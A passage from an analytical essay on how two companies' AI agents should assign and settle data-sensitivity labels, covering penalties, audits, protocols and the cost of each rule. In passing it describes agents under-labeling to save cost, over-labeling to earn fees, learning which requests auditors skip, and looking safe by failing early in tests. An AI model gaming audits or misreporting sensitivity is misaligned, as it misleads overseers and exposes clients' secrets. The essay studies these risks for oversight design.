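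Shipping lines have tried large fines. Hapag-Lloyd's 2019 notice *China - Penalty for Dangerous Goods Misdeclaration* set a penalty of $15,000 per container and made the shipper liable for all resulting costs. Splash247's *Evergreen levies $35,000 per container fine for misdeclared hazardous cargo* reports a higher charge. If inspectors caught 1% of false declarations, these fines would average $150 or $350 per misdeclared container. The inspection figures don't show whether the fines reduced misdeclaration.

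### Reasons to label too high

Penalties can also push labels too high. A labeler blamed for leaks but not for delays will prefer a high label, as US officials often do when they classify documents.

In the invented example, the purchasing agent may be unsure whether a request is sensitive. A high label costs $2 either way, while a low one risks $50 of harm only if the request is sensitive. Counting everyone's costs, the high label is worthwhile if the chance that the request is sensitive is above 4%. With a penalty of $100, the agent would choose the high label only if it was certain. A penalty of $4,900 would lower its threshold to 4%. With Evergreen's $35,000 penalty, it would choose the high label at anything above about 0.6%, and many harmless requests would wait for approval.

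The threshold would be lower still if the delay mostly inconvenienced someone else. A manufacturer that marks everything "confidential" may not notice how much time the law firm spends on precautions.

An executing system can profit from labeling tasks too high. If the law firm charges $20 for a human review that costs it $5, it earns $15 from every unnecessary review. The manufacturer can't easily tell whether a review was needed. A fixed price per request would remove that profit but give the firm a reason to skip reviews. Nobody appears to have measured this kind of overcharging between AI agents.

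Tests can reward excessive caution too. Baek and colleagues noticed an agent that fails early looks safe because it never reaches the step where it could leak something. They left such cases out of the agent's safety score and counted them separately. A company that scores its agents only on leaks would favor labels that stop the work.

### Influencing the operator and the agent

Audits make the other remedies more effective, but the auditor has to see the data and know what the right label was. Because raters agree more on facts than on severity, penalties are fairest for false statements of fact, such as marking an email to a supplier as internal.

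A deposit makes a penalty easier to collect. The operator leaves money with a third party and loses some of it each time it fails an audit. In the example, an operator that under-labeled 10,000 requests could expect to fail about 100 audits. At $100 each, the penalties would total about $10,000, so a much smaller deposit wouldn't cover them. Deposits also tie up the money of honest operators, who will lose some of it through ordinary mistakes.

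Reputation works slowly if it depends on visible harm. After 1,000 under-labeled requests, the operator in the example would still have about a 90% chance of a clean record. Random audits of 1% of requests would almost certainly have caught the under-labeling by then. The record also has to follow the operator, because an operator can retire an agent with a bad reputation and register a new one.

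Liability changes the share of harm that the labeler bears. Raising that share from 2% to 5% would be enough in the example, even with no audits. But someone would have to show that the wrong label caused the harm, and the operator would need $25,000 to pay its share of a $500,000 loss. Two companies could settle much of this in their contract.

All four remedies act on the operator, which has money and customers to lose. They can influence the agent only if the operator or developer builds them into the agent's instructions, training or permissions. The evidence on instructions is mixed, so it is hard to predict what an agent would do if its prompt mentioned a $100 fine. Safety guidelines made Tang and colleagues' agents much more careful, but the models in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' test barely reacted when told to pursue their own payoff.

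Agents may respond more to checks than to fines. In *AURA-Eval*, removing human or other oversight before an action turned 52.3% of previously safe cases unsafe. The agents may have become less careful, but the same action can also become more dangerous when nobody checks it first, so the result isn't clear evidence that checks deter agents.

A developer could subtract audit penalties from the agent's reward during training. The agent might learn to label accurately, or it might learn which requests the auditors never check. Random audits would make that pattern harder to learn. Withdrawing the agent's permission to set low labels is more predictable, because it doesn't depend on how the agent responds to incentives.

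It may be cheaper to reduce what a low label saves. If the law firm could approve routine requests in seconds, and a high label cost the manufacturer 50 cents instead of $2, the accurate label would be cheaper for the manufacturer even without audits. The 50 cents would be less than its $1 share of the expected harm.

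## Dividing the authority between the two systems

The purchasing agent might mark the amended contract as safe to send while the contract agent marks it as confidential. Both agents may be labeling honestly, because each has information the other lacks. The two companies therefore have to agree in advance whose label counts. They could leave the decision to one system, apply the stricter label, appoint a third party, or split the label into parts and have a different authority set each part.

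### One system decides

The best argument for letting the requesting system decide is that its company can stop confidential data before it leaves, and nobody can retrieve the data afterward. OpenClaw Enterprise's *OCIP Protocol Reference* describes an agent protocol that works this way. Each agent has a maximum level it may share, on a scale from "public" to "restricted". The sender's software checks every message against that maximum and blocks anything above it before transmission.

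This arrangement depends on the sender labeling requests competently and honestly. OpenClaw's protocol doesn't depend on this between companies, because it blocks all messages between them and no policy can override the block. Competent and honest labeling is less certain between the manufacturer and the law firm, because the purchasing agent can't see the contract agent's tools and has a reason to set a low sensitivity label.

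The executing system knows its tools and is the last party that can stop the action. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives it this role for permissions: the agent that receives a request authorizes it under its own policies, which may consider the skill requested, the action attempted and the rules on data access. For this to work, the contract agent must be able to reconstruct the manufacturer's purpose and promises from the request. That is a lot to infer, since the receiver has to work out even the operation from the text. An A2A request has no field that names it, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026).

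The executing system also decides too late to prevent some disclosures. If the law firm was never supposed to see the rival supplier's quotation, the disclosure has already happened by the time the contract agent labels it, even if the label is correct.

AGNTCY, an open infrastructure project for AI agents, proposes a compromise. The caller declares which operation it expects, such as restarting one named service. The receiver treats the declaration as untrusted and uses it only to narrow what the caller may do. If the work seems to go beyond the declaration, the receiver refuses or pauses. In August 2026, this was still a proposal and had no registered A2A extension.

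### The stricter label applies

Under the stricter-label rule, only one of the two systems has to detect a problem. The rule also settles a disagreement at once, without waiting for a person. It works well if the two systems make different mistakes and unnecessary restrictions do little harm.

The main objection to this rule is that it gives each system a veto. A contract agent that marked everything confidential would control every exchange, and the purchasing agent could not overrule it. Two honest systems would have a similar problem if one was much more cautious than the other, because the more cautious system's label would always apply, whether or not it was right.

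### A third party decides

A gateway can apply the same policy to both agents, and if neither company runs it, its operator has less reason to favor speed or caution. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a limited version of this for agents that can do a task but can't judge whether another agent is trustworthy enough to take it over. An outside verifier would check the proposed hand-off and approve the permissions that go with it.

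A gateway is useful only if it has enough information to judge how sensitive a request is, and it usually has access to the messages but not to the promises made about their contents. A more serious objection is that every secret would pass through one company, so a single break-in could expose them all. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a central coordinator is a single point of failure and can become a bottleneck.

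A gateway that translates or combines messages can also lose part of a label. In *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols*, Bu (2026) treats gateways as separate parties for security purposes and asks protocol designers to state which claims survive when a message passes through one.

### Each part goes to the party that knows it best

The data owner could decide who may read the data, the tool's operator could state what the action does, and the user could confirm the action's purpose. Each would answer only the question they understand best. If something went wrong, investigators would know whose answer to check.

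*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), an Internet-Draft from July, comes close to this division. A "person server", which the user chooses, handles consent and checks whether a request fits the purpose the user approved. The service the agent wants to use specifies what access the request requires, and an "access server" applies that service's policy. Permissions expire, so if they last an hour, each party can reconsider every hour. The draft controls access to services and doesn't define sensitivity labels, but two companies could divide authority over a label in the same way.

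Bu offers a way to record such a division. For each security claim, designers specify who verifies it, what it applies to, how long it stays valid, and what happens if nobody can verify it. The last item matters most for labels. For example, if the list of readers is missing, the contract agent could hold the data, and if nobody has stated whether an action is reversible, the agent could assume it isn't.

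This arrangement depends on being able to separate the parts and reach the people responsible for them. The strongest objection is that an action can cause harm even when each person handles their own part correctly. For example, the finance director might clear the text of an email, the law firm might correctly describe the effect of sending it, and the purchasing manager might confirm the delivery date, without any of them knowing that the manufacturer's lawyers suspended the negotiation that morning. Getting three answers also takes longer than getting one, and any of the three parties can block the action.

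### What each rule costs

An invented example shows how the first three rules compare. Of 10,000 requests, 200 are sensitive. The requesting system misses 20% of the sensitive ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The executing system misses 30% and wrongly flags 5%. A miss costs $5,000 and a false alarm costs $20. If the two systems' errors are independent, the results are:

| Whose label counts | Sensitive requests missed | False alarms | Total cost |
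|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting system | 40 | 98 | $201,960 |
| Executing system | 60 | 490 | $309,800 |
| Whichever is stricter | 12 | 583 | About $71,700 |

Under the stricter-label rule, a sensitive request gets through only if both systems miss it. The requesting system misses 40 sensitive requests, and the executing system misses 30% of those, which leaves 12. Compared with the requesting system alone, the rule catches 28 more sensitive requests and raises 485 more false alarms. Each additional catch therefore comes with about 17 false alarms, which cost roughly $350, and avoids a $5,000 loss.

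Now suppose both companies use the same model, and the executing system misses all 40 requests that the requesting system misses, plus 20 others. The stricter-label rule then misses the same 40. It costs about $211,700, $9,700 more than ignoring the executing system's label, because that label adds only false alarms.

Using models from different companies may not solve this. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a set of safety questions, the correlation was 0.60.

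Among the study's leading models, pairs from different companies had about the same error correlation as pairs of Google's Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found more shared errors between models from the same developer, so using different developers may help somewhat. Both studies found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. When Hossain and colleagues paired a leading model with a small, less accurate one, the correlation was only 0.07.

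The next table applies these correlations to the misses in the invented example:

| Relationship between the two systems' misses | Missed by both | Cost of the stricter-label rule |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12 | $71,700 |
| Correlation of 0.07 | About 15 | $84,500 |
| Correlation of 0.56 | About 33 | $174,300 |
| Executing system misses everything the requesting system misses | 40 | $211,700 |

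The judges in the study compared answers rather than labeling data, so the middle rows only illustrate how quickly the benefit shrinks. At 0.56, the rule still saves money compared with the requesting system alone, but only about a fifth as much as when errors are independent.

A second labeler is therefore most valuable if it fails for different reasons than the first. Another kind of AI model may not be different enough, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between two kinds of AI judge. A simple program that checks the recipient's address, or a label the data owner applied earlier, would probably share fewer of a language model's mistakes.

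Comparing the two labels can't reveal mistakes that both systems make. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains that shared errors that are consistent with each other leave no contradiction to detect. In the same-model case, the two systems disagree about 20 sensitive requests, all of which the requesting system has already flagged, while 40 more get through because both systems miss them.

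### When the requesting system labels too low

Now suppose the requesting system under-labels 80% of sensitive requests, perhaps because low labels save it money. If it sets the labels alone, it misses 160 sensitive requests and costs $801,960. Having the executing system set them alone still costs $309,800. If the two systems' errors are independent, using the stricter of their two labels misses 48 and costs about $251,700.

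Even if the requesting system also misses all 60 of the requests that the executing system misses, the rule costs about $311,700, only $1,900 more than the executing system alone. The rule therefore limits the damage a dishonest sender can do, as long as the executing system labels requests independently. If the contract agent checks a draft less carefully because it is marked "public", its miss rate will rise with the sender's, so it should assign its own label before it reads the sender's label.

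### When false alarms cost too much

The ranking changes if false alarms are expensive enough. In the original example, the stricter-label rule is cheapest until a false alarm costs about $289, which a lawyer could easily charge for an hour's review. Above that, the requesting system alone is cheaper. Other assumptions move the limit:

| Situation | The stricter-label rule stops being cheapest when a false alarm costs more than |
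|---|---|
| Original example | $289 |
| Errors have a correlation of 0.56 | $77 |
| Only 20 of the 10,000 requests are sensitive | $28 |
| Requesting system misses 80% | $644 |

In the last row, letting the executing system set the label alone becomes the cheapest choice. The third row shows the problem for companies that rarely handle secrets. Their agents will raise almost as many false alarms, with far fewer leaks to prevent.

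The example has no error rates for splitting the label into parts, but it shows how accurate the authorities would have to be. If their combined decision wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, it would have to miss less than 7% of sensitive ones to cost less than the stricter-label rule with independent errors. With a correlation of 0.56, less than 17% would be enough. Nobody appears to have measured how often data owners, tool operators and users get these decisions right together. Asking them also takes time, which these figures leave out.

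A company can limit that time by asking a person only when the two systems disagree. If their errors are independent, they would disagree about 654 of the 10,000 requests, 76 of them sensitive. People would spend about 55 hours on these, at five minutes each. The stricter label could apply until a person answers, so that a slow answer causes a delay rather than a leak.

### Settling a disagreement

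The two companies can agree on a short procedure:

1. Hold the disputed action and keep the stricter label on the data. Continue any work that doesn't depend on the answer.
2. State which part of the label is in dispute.
3. Ask the party with authority over that part.
4. Record both labels, the decision, who made it and exactly what it covers.
5. If no answer arrives before the time limit, don't take the action.

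A2A already supports the first steps. An agent can mark a task as needing authorization, and it must normally explain what authorization it needs. The requesting side can then negotiate, correct the request, reject it or contact someone else. "Clause 12 may reveal the ceiling price" is a better explanation than "too sensitive", because the finance director can check it and the purchasing manager can see that the question isn't about the delivery date.

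The protocol doesn't define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. AGNTCY also says that agents must not assume an approval covers later messages in the same task. The record should therefore limit the approval to one text and one recipient, as with a single-use release, and state when it expires.

Both companies need their own record of each exchange. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the agent that performs a task decides which messages to keep in its history, and the requesting side may miss updates if it disconnects. OpenClaw Enterprise has the sender and the receiver log each exchange separately, including which data they shared or withheld.

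Limits on rounds and time also stop two agents from arguing indefinitely. OpenClaw's protocol allows three rounds by default before the exchange must go to a person, and the agents can't extend an exchange that has already started. The exchange expires after 24 hours unless the company sets another limit. A question about a delivery date might need an answer within an hour, while one about the rival supplier's contract might take days.

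Tomašev and colleagues propose a different procedure for disputes over finished work. A task counts as successful unless the delegating side challenges it within a set period, and both sides put up money that they can lose. If software can't resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides. That could work for a poor summary, which the law firm can redo or refund. It doesn't suit the email, because the supplier would still know the ceiling price even after a successful challenge.

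### When the reason for a label is secret

Suppose the contract agent requests a stricter label because the law firm also represents the rival supplier. Explaining this to the manufacturer could breach the firm's duty to its other client. The firm can still state the restriction without giving the reason.

Hardt applies a similar separation to a task's purpose. The agent and the person server keep the full description, while other services receive only the approver's address and a hash, a short code computed from the description. Nobody can recover the text from the hash, but anyone who later receives the text can confirm that it matches. A label could refer to its reason in the same way.

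But a hash doesn't protect a short reason that someone can guess. If the supplier suspects that the reason is "ceiling price €97", it can hash that phrase and check whether the result matches. Adding a long, secret random number to the text before hashing it prevents this.

Refusals can reveal secrets too. A2A requires agents to check a caller's permission before any operation that could reveal whether something exists. The specification's sample error message covers both a task that doesn't exist and a task the caller isn't allowed to see. The law firm could use one standard refusal for conflicts of interest, lack of capacity and company policy, so the manufacturer couldn't tell which applied.

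Asking for permission can itself disclose information. If the manufacturer asks the rival whether the supplier may see the rival's quotation, the rival learns who else is negotiating. The manufacturer should therefore assume the rival would refuse, and leave the quotation out without asking.

Nobody can properly contest a label without knowing the reason for it, and a company could use that secrecy to cover an ordinary mistake. An outside lawyer whom both companies trust could read the reason and report only whether it supports the label.

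### When the executing system refuses

The executing system should be able to refuse even if everyone else approves. The finance director may decide that the supplier can read a price, but that doesn't oblige the law firm to send it. In A2A, an agent can reject a task at the start or after learning more, and the task's "rejected" state is final.

A refusal doesn't change the data label. The law firm must still protect or delete the draft it received, and the manufacturer still needs authorization to release the price elsewhere.

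The manufacturer might then take the same request to another firm. That is reasonable if the first firm was too busy, but dangerous if it refused because of the risk. If four executing systems each independently miss 30% of sensitive requests, there is a 76% chance that at least one accepts a given sensitive request. A new request should therefore include the record of any earlier refusal, although a dishonest sender could leave it out.

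Agents may also refuse too rarely. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a tendency to please and follow instructions may make agents reluctant to challenge or reject a request. For known dangers, such as sending a client's secret to the opposing side, the law firm would do better to write the refusal into ordinary code.

### Chains of three or more systems

Suppose the contract agent hands the amendment to a translation agent, which uses a terminology service run by a fourth company. If every system can raise the label, false alarms accumulate. Four systems that each wrongly flag 5% of harmless requests would together flag 18.5% of them, if their errors are independent.

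Splitting the label works better here because most of the authority stays with the same people. The finance director still decides who may read the ceiling price, and the purchasing manager still decides what the amendment is for. Only the description of effects changes as each new tool comes into use. But every system has to pass on each restriction with the name of its owner. If each hand-off lost 2% of the restrictions, nearly 10% would be gone after five hand-offs.

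Permission to use the data should narrow with each delegation. Ibrahim and Li propose a framework that requires this and lets each delegation carry conditions, such as an expiry time or a requirement for secure hardware. They argue that ordinary access tokens are poorly suited to such chains because their contents are fixed once issued. Under the proposed framework, the translation agent could receive access for one hour to the two clauses that need translating, but not to the price list.

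Questions have to go back from the receiving agent to the one that sent the request. In AGNTCY's example, an engineer asks one agent to find out why an online checkout is slow, and that agent hands the work to a specialist agent. The specialist finds that it needs to restart the payment service, so it pauses its task. The first agent then pauses its own task, and the engineer sees the proposed restart alongside the original goal. A2A supports this chain of pauses but has no standard field for naming the operation and no standard format for the approval.

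If the approval comes back through the chain as a credential, every agent along the way may be able to read it. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* recommends making such a credential usable only by the agent that asked for it and encrypting any sensitive contents. Otherwise, an agent in the middle could use an approval meant for another agent.

The manufacturer may have no contract with the translation company. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the law firm check its subcontractor's work and sign a report, and that the manufacturer check whether the firm did this properly. They also propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for what happens further along the chain or stop and get new authority from a person. The law firm could accept liability for a mistranslation, since money can compensate for it, but it should get a person's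 approval before passing on the ceiling price.

### The contract email, part by part

For the email to the supplier, the division would look like this:

| Question | Who decides | If there is no answer |
|---|---|---|
| May the supplier see the ceiling price? | Finance director | Leave it out |
| May the supplier see the rival's quotation? | Rival supplier, through its confidentiality agreement | Leave it out |
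| Does the email leave the firm, and can anyone recall it? | Law firm, using facts from the email provider | Treat it as irreversible |
| Does the manufacturer want to offer this delivery date? | Purchasing manager | Return the email unsent |

The purchasing agent sends the draft with a list of permitted readers for each clause and a note that the new date will commit the manufacturer and still needs the manager's approval. The contract agent assigns its own labels to the draft before reading that list. Their labels differ only on clause 12, which the purchasing agent marked as readable by the supplier, although a sentence there seems to paraphrase the margin comment about the ceiling price.

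The contract agent holds the email and sends its question about clause 12 through the manufacturer's software to the finance director, with a two-hour limit. Meanwhile, it finishes the summary for the manager, which doesn't depend on the answer. Only the finance director can answer, because the manager may read the price but not release it. Los Alamos failed to make this distinction. The finance director replies that the sentence reveals the ceiling and must come out.

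The contract agent removes the sentence and checks the new text. The manager then approves the date and the recipient's address, which the finance director's authority wouldn't have covered. Similarly, Hegseth's authority to declassify didn't make Signal a suitable channel. Both companies record the two labels for clause 12, the finance director's decision, and the exact text the manager approved.

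If the finance director hadn't replied within two hours, the contract agent would have returned the email unsent. If the contract agent had missed the paraphrase too, there would have been no disagreement, and nobody would have asked the finance director.
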